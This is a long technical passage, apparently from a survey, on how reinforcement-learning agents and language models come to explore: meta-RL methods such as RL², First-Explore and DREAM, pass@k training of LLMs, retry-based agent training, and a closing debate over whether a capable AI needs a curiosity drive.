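The best run averaged 263,111 points. The search still uses RND to measure novelty, but it has no intrinsic return, so the designers don't have to choose a discount factor for curiosity or decide whether curiosity should continue past game over. The search does need to restore the game to earlier positions, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot.

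## Networks trained only for reward over repeated episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. If an unknown task stays the same for several episodes and the return covers all of them, training for reward alone should produce exploration without a curiosity bonus.

### How RL² learns to explore

RL², a method from Duan and colleagues, trains a network in a series of trials. Each trial uses a randomly drawn task, such as a maze with a hidden target, which the network plays for a fixed number of episodes. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. Its internal activity persists across episodes and resets only when a new trial begins.

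The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total discounted reward over the whole trial, so actions also get credit for rewards in later episodes. If a detour in the first episode leads to a higher reward in the second, training makes the detour more likely.

In small mazes with two episodes per trial, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the network was using what it had learned in the first. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. But this is an easy case for exploration. The network has to find the target to earn any reward in the first episode, so it gives up no reward by searching.

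Slot machines are a better test. Duan and colleagues drew each machine's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared RL² with several standard rules, including a greedy one that always plays the machine with the highest estimated payout.

| Game | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 plays | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
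| 5 machines, 100 plays | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 5 machines, 500 plays | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 machines, 500 plays | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

Over ten plays, deliberate exploration helps so little that the greedy rule does as well as the Gittins index. Over 500 plays with five machines, the greedy rule falls 25 points behind. RL² does well at every number of plays but struggles in the largest game. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index in that game too. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but training for reward had not produced it.

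Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in random environments with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed algorithm. They suggest that RL² does better in short runs because it starts exploiting sooner. Ten episodes of ten steps are too few to estimate the roughly 140 unknown quantities that describe such an environment.

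### Why the ideal network is Bayes-optimal

The distribution that training tasks are drawn from acts as a prior. The average reward over many training tasks estimates the expected reward under that prior, so the policy that maximizes this average is Bayes-optimal. The designer doesn't have to write down the prior or calculate the value of information.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial as a single long episode in which the task's identity is a hidden part of the state. The best action then depends on the visible state and the agent's current beliefs about the task.

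In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training produces optimal play. They trained networks with memory on two-machine games of 20 plays, and the networks earned virtually the same reward as a player who follows the Gittins index. A second network could convert the trained networks' internal states into the counts of payouts and failures that an optimal player keeps, and convert those counts back, with little error. The index is only very nearly optimal in these games because they had a fixed length.

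A Bayes-optimal agent can also search more efficiently than one that uses posterior sampling, because it can plan a route that checks several guesses about the task instead of one. *VariBAD* (2019) trains a network to estimate the agent's beliefs about the task explicitly and bases the policy on them. In a small example, the agent's behavior was close to Bayes-optimal.

### Three conditions for exploration

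Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent trained only to maximize reward will explore under three conditions:

- **Recurring structure.** The task repeats, so that early information stays useful.
- **Memory.** The agent can use what happened in earlier episodes.
- **Long-horizon credit.** Training connects an action with rewards in later episodes.

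The agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate. One task was a game with three slot machines, where an episode is a single play. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal after *t* steps earns a reward of 1/*t*.

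After each episode, the task changes with probability 1/*n*, so each task lasts *n* episodes on average. This chance of a change has the same effect on the best strategy as discounting by 1 − 1/*n* per episode. The researchers also discounted by 0.9 per episode, which makes the combined factor 0.9 × (1 − 1/*n*). The second column below gives the resulting total weight of all later episodes. The scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for a player who already knows the task.

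| *n* | Weight of later episodes | ε-greedy, machines | Thompson sampling, machines | Trained network, machines | Trained network, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

These weights are large enough to change the best strategy. In the maze with two one-way doors, an agent that opens the right door gives up 3.5 in reward but raises the average reward of each later round by 1. With these weights, the agent should open the door at *n* = 30 or 10 but not at *n* = 3.

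Rentschler and Roberts varied the network's memory by changing how many tokens of the record it received. In the machine game, the score was 0.704 with 1,024 tokens, 0.792 with 256, 0.574 with 128, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. The grid needs more memory because its episodes are longer, and the score there fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256 and about zero with 64. More memory didn't always raise the score, but with too little the agent did no better than random.

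Setting the discount factor between episodes to zero removes the third condition, because training then ignores all rewards after the current episode. The grid score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but surprisingly, performance in the machine game did not get appreciably worse.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to "pseudo-Thompson sampling". They suggest that the network's estimates vary with the details of its record, much like the random draws in Thompson sampling, which explores without looking ahead. As evidence, they ran the network many times on the same machines, each time after a different stretch of random play. Its choices differed widely between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience.

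### Did the networks explore?

Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration mainly from reward, arguing that an agent that doesn't explore will settle for whatever it finds first. But the score also depends on how much there is to gain. Neither ε-greedy nor Thompson sampling uses *n*, yet both scores fall to about zero as *n* shrinks. A player knows nothing about a new set of machines before the first play, so even one who learned everything from that play could score at most 0.97 at *n* = 30, 0.90 at *n* = 10 and 0.67 at *n* = 3. At *n* = 1, every play is on new machines and no strategy can beat chance. The falling scores therefore show that repetition makes learning useful, but not that the network explores more when tasks last longer.

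The memory results have the same weakness. An agent that forgets which machine gave rewards can't return to it, so its score would fall even if it explored as much as before.

Doing better than Thompson sampling isn't strong evidence of exploration either. In Duan and colleagues' ten-play games, the greedy rule also beat Thompson sampling, by 6.6 to 5.7. With three equally promising machines, a greedy player tries a second one as soon as the first fails, because the untested machines now have higher estimates. This switching may be enough to explain, without any form of Thompson sampling, why removing credit between episodes did so little harm in the machine game.

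Ordinary estimation errors can also make the network's choices vary. When several machines look equally good, small errors decide which one it plays, and these errors matter less once the evidence favors one machine. Under Thompson sampling, choices also depend on how often each machine has been played. Suppose one machine has paid once in two plays, another has paid 50 times in 100, and an alternative is known to pay 60% of the time. Both machines have an estimated payout rate of 50%, but with a uniform prior, Thompson sampling would choose the first over the alternative 35% of the time and the second over the alternative only 2% of the time. If the network's errors are equally large for both machines, it should try them equally often. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

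In ten runs on one grid layout, the agent spent 85% of its steps in the first three episodes on the starting square and the one next to it, and about 9% in holes. From the eighth episode on, it spent 73% on those two squares and only 0.2% in holes, and it sometimes reached the goal. It was clearly learning from its mistakes and gradually going further. But this doesn't show that it entered unfamiliar squares to gain reward in later episodes, because searching for the goal can also bring reward in the current one. That probably explains why the grid score was still 0.408 without credit between episodes.

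The training data also weakens the claim that exploration needs no separate mechanism. All of it came from uniformly random actions, which supplied the exploration needed for training, so the network never had to choose what to try. At test time, the researchers also filled the network's record with random play before it made its first choice. The network's early choices were scattered, which suggests that this play came from other tasks and revealed little about the current one. However, the random play did give each run a different starting point.

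Researchers could test this more directly with a design like the Horizon Task's. They would show networks trained at *n* = 3 and *n* = 30 the same history, in which the less familiar machine looks slightly worse, and compare the networks' next choices.

### When training for reward teaches an agent not to explore

Even when all three conditions are met, training may fail to find the best policy. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang et al., 2018) reports that RL² agents in a complicated grid world would find one goal and then stop exploring, although the grid could contain several.

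*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) traces this kind of failure to the start of training. An untrained network doesn't yet know how to use a discovery, so exploring only lowers its reward. Training therefore discourages exploration, and without exploration the network never learns to use discoveries.

The two-door maze shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a network opens the right door in the first of ten rounds and afterward chooses the better door with probability *q* in each round. A correct choice earns 7 on average and a wrong one 1.5, so the expected total is

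2.5 + 9 × (7*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*)) = 16 + 49.5*q*.

Always going left earns 60, so exploring is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.89. A network that still chooses at random after seeing the right room has *q* = 0.5 and earns about 41, so training pushes it toward the left door. Lengthening the trial to 100 rounds lowers the threshold only to 0.82, because the extra rounds bring more mistakes as well as more opportunities for reward.

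Norman and Clune tested three tasks where exploring is costly at first:

- **Slot machines.** One machine always pays 0.5 and the others pay 0 on average, though some are much better. A game has 100 plays.
- **Dark treasure rooms.** The agent moves around a grid without seeing what it contains. Hidden objects have values spread evenly between −4 and 2, and the agent collects whatever it steps on.
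- **Ray maze.** Three visible objects in a maze are each worth 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. Only the first object the agent reaches in an episode counts.

In the treasure rooms, trying an untested object reduces the agent's reward by 1 on average, but one in three objects has a positive value, averaging 1. By the rough rule for the value of a test, trying an object is worthwhile if the agent can return to it in more than three later episodes, and each trial lasted ten episodes.

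| Task | Random | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 5.2 | 56.1 | – | – | 127.7 |
| Dark treasure rooms | −5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Ray maze | −0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Four of the five RL² networks learned to play only the machine that gives a reward of 0.5, for a total of exactly 50. In the ray maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place. HyperX adds a bonus for novel states that fades to zero during training, but the bonus didn't overcome the penalty for exploring.

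When Norman and Clune changed the guaranteed payout from 0.5 to 0, RL² did well, even though this version offers less reward. Removing the negative average from the treasure rooms also helped the older methods. These comparisons are strong evidence that the early loss of reward causes the failure. But First-Explore still did better than the older methods in the easier versions, so some of its lead must have other causes.

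Rentschler and Roberts' networks probably avoided this trap because their training data was random. The data kept including the results of every action, even actions that had looked bad so far. Their slot machines also included no safe option with a known payout.

### Separating exploration from exploitation

First-Explore trains two policies. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in its own episode, using what the explore policy has found. The explore policy is trained only to improve the exploit policy's next episode, regardless of its own reward. After training, Norman and Clune test how many exploration episodes give the highest total reward over the trial, then use the exploit policy for the rest. The length of the trial affects only the number of exploration episodes, so they can change the length without retraining the policies.

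In the treasure rooms, the best plan was to explore for two episodes and exploit for eight. It earned 2.0, while a hand-written plan with one perfect exploration episode followed by perfect exploitation earned 1.78. In the ray maze, no strategy could average more than 0.64, so First-Explore's 0.47 was fairly close.

The method has its own short horizon because the explore policy is trained only to help the next exploit episode. The policy may therefore miss a discovery that becomes useful only after a second discovery. It also explores without regard to penalties, which Norman and Clune warn could be dangerous for a robot in a real kitchen.

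They present the need to give up early reward as a previously unrecognized problem. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) had already described a closely related problem, which arises even when the first episode's reward doesn't count. For example, an agent can't tell that finding ingredients is useful until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. In the paper's simplest example, only one action reveals the task. With eight actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent that undervalues this action tries it about once in 80 episodes, so it gets few chances to learn to use the information.

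Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle by giving each training task an identification number:

1. An encoder turns the number into a short code, and the exploitation policy learns to solve the task with this code. A penalty removes details from the code that don't affect the reward.
2. The exploration policy earns a reward for each step that makes the code easier to infer from what the agent has seen.
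3. In a new task, where the number is useless, a decoder infers the code from the exploration episode and passes it to the exploitation policy.

One test was a grid where colored buses lead to different places and a map shows their routes. DREAM learned to read the map in the first episode and take the right bus in the second. Stadie and colleagues' method, which ignores rewards from exploration episodes but still trains a single network, did no better than an agent that never explored. Perfect Thompson sampling also fails here, because it always acts as if its current guess about the routes were true and so has no reason to read the map.

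In a 3D version, a sign behind a barrier shows which color of object gives a reward of 1, and the wrong color gives a reward of −1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign, while the agents trained as a single system stayed away from all the objects. Overall, DREAM received 90% more reward than earlier methods.

DREAM and First-Explore solve somewhat different problems. DREAM's objective leaves out the reward of the exploration episode, so it suits a robot that can practice before it starts work. Beck and colleagues point out that ignoring that reward encourages risk-taking. First-Explore chooses the amount of exploration based on the total reward, including what the agent loses while exploring. DREAM's reward for information is intrinsic, though limited to information that helps with the task, so its success is evidence against relying on extrinsic reward alone, at least with the training methods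 of the time.

### Newer objectives

Some work still treats exploration episodes separately. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes Stadie and colleagues' approach as an option for training language agents and finds that it helps on a task that requires several rounds of searching.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, produce exploration without memory between attempts. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of *M* independent tries. Suppose one of two machines pays 1 and the other nothing, and the first is the good one with probability 0.75. A policy that picks the first machine with probability *p* then scores

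0.75 × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ) + 0.25 × (1 − *p*ᴹ).

With one try, the best policy always picks the first machine and scores 0.75. With two tries, it picks the first machine with probability 0.75 and scores 0.81. With five, that probability falls to 0.57 and the score rises to 0.97. Random choice helps because repeating the same choice can't improve the best result. An agent with memory could do better by switching machines after a failure, which guarantees a payout within two tries.

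An agent usually can't replay the same moment of a video game several times, so the practical version uses estimates of the reward each action would earn. It also allows fractional values of *M*. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it outperformed a standard algorithm with a bonus for random behavior, and it worked best with *M* between 1.2 and 1.4. On Craftax, a larger survival game, the two performed about equally well.

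Uncertainty may not explain all of this benefit. Even when the rewards are fully known, setting *M* above 1 slows the policy's convergence on the best action, so the agent keeps trying alternatives for longer.

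## Language models trained for one attempt or for many

ReMax scores a policy by the best of several tries, but most reinforcement learning scores each try separately. Researchers face the same choice when they train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

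### How rewarding single answers narrows a model

The most common algorithm, GRPO, repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
3. The algorithm makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

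Training for one attempt aims to raise the probability that a single answer is correct. An answer receives no extra reward for differing from the others, so the model has no incentive to keep a second approach.

Training also strengthens whichever correct approach the model already uses most. Suppose a model solves a problem with approach A 70% of the time and approach B 20% of the time, and fails the other 10%. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per approach, the average change in a score is proportional to the approach's probability times its advantage. A and B work equally well, so they have the same advantage, but A's score rises 3.5 times as much because the model samples it more often. B's share of the correct answers therefore shrinks.

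If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs a new approach on such problems.

### Diversity and information

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.10, a pass@8 of 0.57 and a pass@64 of 0.999.

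To estimate pass@k, researchers sample *n* answers, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.77. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the first formula would give only 0.66, and this shortcut is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that the estimator is correct on average and that no such estimator exists when *n* is smaller than *k*.

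Suppose that exactly one of two methods solves a problem. The working method is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the model has no other information about which one it is. Two independent attempts then follow the same formula as the two machines in the ReMax example.

| Attempts | Best strategy | Success on the first attempt | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
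| Two, independent | A 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Two, with memory | A, then B if A fails | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Training a model for many independent attempts rewards diversity, which lowers its success on the first attempt. If the model can remember its earlier attempts, it can use what they revealed instead of relying on randomness. For example, if either method A or method B must be right and A fails, the model can switch to B.

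### When the base model overtakes the trained one

In this example, a model trained for one attempt always picks A and scores 0.6, no matter how many independent attempts it gets. An untrained model that picks each method half the time scores 0.5 with one attempt, but 0.75 with two and 0.996 with eight.

Real models show the same crossing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On the Minerva quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but steadily lowered pass@256. Raising the trained model's temperature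 until its output was as random as the base model's helped only slightly.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more reliable at solutions they could already produce, but doesn't teach them new ones. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every *k*.

Some successes at large *k* may be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

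However, guessing is unlikely to explain the whole crossing. Yue and colleagues also found it in coding tasks, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They then read the base model's answers to 25 elementary mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one in eight of the model's answers to a problem is correct, pass@256 is practically 1, so further training on that problem can't raise it but can still narrow the model's range of approaches. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from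 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems stopped being solvable. Some of the gains could be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts still has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer in the current group, penalizing the wrong answers, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

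Their full method gives most weight to such problems. On the 2025 AIME, it achieved a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 10.8% and 46.7% for GRPO and 7.4% and 53.3% for the base model. The contest has only 30 problems, so the pass@256 figures correspond to 19 problems for their method, 14 for GRPO and 16 for the base model.

The loss of coverage also depends on the task. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@64 on mathematics but lowered it on code for models with ordinary fine-tuning. Models whose earlier training included random noise, to keep their answers varied, improved in three of the four code tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that concentrating on one approach helps with easy problems, but that the model must keep its approaches varied for borderline ones.

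### Training for pass@k

Training on pass@k treats easy and hard problems differently without having to label them. In the simplest version of Walder and Karkhanis's method, each correct answer earns *k*/*n*. A wrong answer earns *k*/*n* times the probability that *k* − 1 of the other answers, picked at random, include a correct one. With 16 answers and *k* = 8, the rewards are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Difference |
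|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |

With *k* = 1, the difference would be 0.0625 in every row. Training for eight attempts therefore puts more weight on rare successes and almost stops changing the model once half the answers are correct, so the model keeps its other approaches.

Walder and Karkhanis trained models for one attempt or for eight, then measured success on new problems:

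| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for 1 | Pass@1, trained for 8 | Pass@16, trained for 1 | Pass@16, trained for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |

On mathematics and code, training for eight attempts slightly lowered the success rate on a single attempt. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for eight attempts greatly improved the success rates for both one attempt and eight. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this improvement to better exploration.

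*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@1 can fall during pass@k training. For any single problem, a change that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k, so the two measures conflict only between problems. Pass@k training multiplies each problem's influence by *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where *p* is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. This favors problems that the model rarely solves.

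In the two-method example, suppose A works on 60% of problems, B works on the rest, and the model currently picks A 80% of the time. Under pass@1 training, the pull toward A is 0.6 and the pull toward B is 0.4, so the model moves further toward A. With *k* = 2, the pull toward A is multiplied by 0.4 and the pull toward B by 1.6, which gives 0.24 and 0.64. The model then moves toward B, and its pass@1 falls. If the model could distinguish the two kinds of problem, it could use the right method for each, and the pass@1 and pass@2 objectives would not conflict.

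Lowering *k* during training can avoid the loss. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with *k* = 8 for 1,500 steps and with *k* = 1 after that. It had a higher pass@*k* for every *k* above 1 than a model trained with *k* = 1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. Starting with the larger *k* makes sense because variety is most useful while the training algorithm has many updates left.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, also trained for pass@k first and pass@1 second. On logic and number puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 30.8%, compared with 12.9% after pass@1 training alone. The gain for a 32-billion-parameter model was much smaller, from 45.2% to 46.8%. The small model improved most on cryptography puzzles, where its score rose from 1.2% to 96.9%. The larger model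 reached 95.8% on these with pass@1 training alone, so starting with pass@k may help most when ordinary training gets stuck.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that Walder and Karkhanis's estimators can give answers too much credit, and proposes a correction.

### Agents that remember their earlier attempts

Pass@k training keeps the attempts independent, so no attempt can use what another revealed. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind RL² to language models. Its method, LaMer, lets an agent try a task up to three times. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from the same position with a record of the failed attempt and the reflection in the prompt. Each attempt also gets credit for later success, with a discount factor of 0.6 per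 attempt.

The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method for training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online store).

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
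| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

First-attempt success fell in the two tasks that hide information from the agent, but not in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. This is consistent with the agents giving up some early success to learn more.

A variation on the two-method example shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose one of three methods works, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent can either try the methods in order or use its first attempt for a test that reveals which one works. If success on the second attempt has weight γ, trying the methods in order has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.3γ, and testing first has a value of γ. Testing is better if γ is above 0.57, even though the first attempt then always fails. LaMer's default γ of 0.6 is just above this threshold. In the experiments, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best for MineSweeper.

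The success rates alone don't prove that the agents used information from their failures. An agent that succeeds 44.1% of the time on every MineSweeper board would reach 82.5% within three independent attempts, so more varied attempts could also explain the rise to 74.4%. LaMer's agents varied their actions more than agents with ordinary training. But what they remembered also affected their success. In Sokoban, agents that kept only their reflections reached 56.4%, while those that kept only the record of their moves reached 34.8%. A more direct test would be to give the same trained agent three attempts with its memory and three without. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a related measure that varies the number of independent samples separately from the number of rounds of interaction.

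LaMer used as many attempts per update as ordinary training, but training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another. Another approach is to retry only part of a task. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents identify their decisive mistake and start again from that point. Their success rate within two or three attempts was on average about 11.5% higher than with a method that repeats the whole task, and they needed about 42% fewer turns than with full retries. Like Mhammedi and Cohan's search in Montezuma's Revenge, this works only if the environment can return to an earlier position.

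Tests on unfamiliar games provide better evidence that agents can learn a general way of using several attempts. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The models played three episodes of each game and could see the full record of their play. Their reward was the number of successes. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the new games and did much better than a model with ordinary training.

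How much an agent should sacrifice also depends on which episodes are rewarded. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents for games against other players and uses the reward of the final episode, so an agent can lose earlier episodes while studying its opponent and still earn the full reward.

### Retries that improve the first attempt

Remembering failures during training can also help a model that gets only one attempt afterwards. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) adds retries to GRPO. During training, a model that answers wrongly sees its answer, is told that it was wrong and tries again. In the main tests, only the first answer counts.

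On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 31.0% on the first attempt after this training, compared with 28.8% after GRPO and 19.0% before any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved less over GRPO, from 21.1% to 22.0%. Although retries require extra text, the smallest model needed 39% fewer tokens to match the best accuracy of GRPO with twice as many independent answers per problem. During training, the share of retries that repeated the same wrong answer quickly fell to nearly zero, while independent first answers duplicated each other about as often as under GRPO. The retries therefore differed because the model had seen its mistake, not because its answers had become more random.

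Dao and colleagues allowed one retry in most experiments. A second retry added little for the smallest model, because by the end of training more than 90% of its sequences already succeeded within two attempts.

Unlike LaMer, ReAPO gives each attempt credit only for its own result, which may explain why first-attempt success rose. A version that gave the whole sequence a single reward did worse. The derivation assumes that a failed answer affects later attempts only by having failed, so one failure can't be more informative than another. The retries give the training algorithm more correct answers to learn from, but the model has no incentive to sacrifice its first attempt, so in the three-method example it would never use that attempt on the test.

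## Whether a capable agent needs a curiosity drive

The RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge explored because its designers added a reward for novelty, but networks trained for reward over repeated episodes can learn to explore without a novelty reward. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a capable agent needs curiosity, or whether curiosity only makes up for an agent's inability to calculate what information is worth.

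Part of the disagreement is about what "curiosity" means. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four features that formal accounts of curiosity share. The agent has a model that predicts its environment, updates it from experience, receives an intrinsic reward when the model improves, and chooses actions with that reward in view. An agent that investigates only to earn more extrinsic reward later lacks the third feature, so it isn't curious in this sense.

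### Investigating without enjoying it

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need to enjoy discovery, and wouldn't choose to start enjoying it if it didn't already. They are responding to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to share human values such as curiosity.

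They accept that an agent with no interest in learning would do badly. But an agent that doesn't enjoy learning for its own sake can still investigate because it has estimated the value of the information.

Some discoveries turn out to be useful in ways nobody could have estimated. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity, for example, might find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent without a curiosity drive could still make such discoveries by learning from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might check every strange noise in the house, dig up discolored soil only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as results come in.

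Their case depends on this answer, which is strong. Evolution could favor curiosity about strange noises only because investigating them had been useful before, so a built-in drive also relies on past cases. But evolution acted over a vast number of lifetimes, and an agent would need training data or a prior of similar breadth to do as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an agent wouldn't add a curiosity drive to itself by imagining a drug that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors because they want to go somewhere. Someone who loved opening them might keep opening and closing the door and never get to the grocery store.

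In another of their examples, an AI that wants only tasty cheesecake controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn the rest into the best cheesecake it has found and never try anything new again. Giving up one galaxy in a billion is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecake better by more than about one part in a billion. The long horizon justifies a huge amount of exploration, but an AI with no taste for novelty can still stop exploring.

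Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely rely on pure calculation, but they do not consider this guaranteed. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Their argument therefore supports a claim about what a very capable agent needs better than it supports a prediction of what training will produce.

### When the calculation is too expensive

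The main reply is that real agents can't do the calculation. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows how the computation grows for an agent that plans to learn as much as possible. With four actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means checking 40¹⁰ sequences, or about ten quadrillion. Planning for reward in an unknown environment has the same problem.

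A curiosity drive replaces this search with an immediate signal, as the reward for opening boxes did. On this basis, Csaky (2026) proposes a research program in which agents with limited resources pursue learning progress for its own sake.

Zhou and Bornstein (2024) connect these limits to the planning horizon. They contrast calculating the value of information with rules that take less computation and only track what the agent has already seen. Planning far ahead helps when the agent's model of its environment is accurate. When the model is incomplete, a shorter planning horizon keeps the agent from relying too heavily on a few observations. Exploration improves the model, so it can make longer plans worthwhile.

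But an agent that can't calculate exactly wouldn't necessarily need a curiosity drive, because it could use rough guesses in the rule *c* < *N* × *p* × *g*. Even with poor guesses, it would explore less as *N* fell, which a fixed bonus doesn't achieve.

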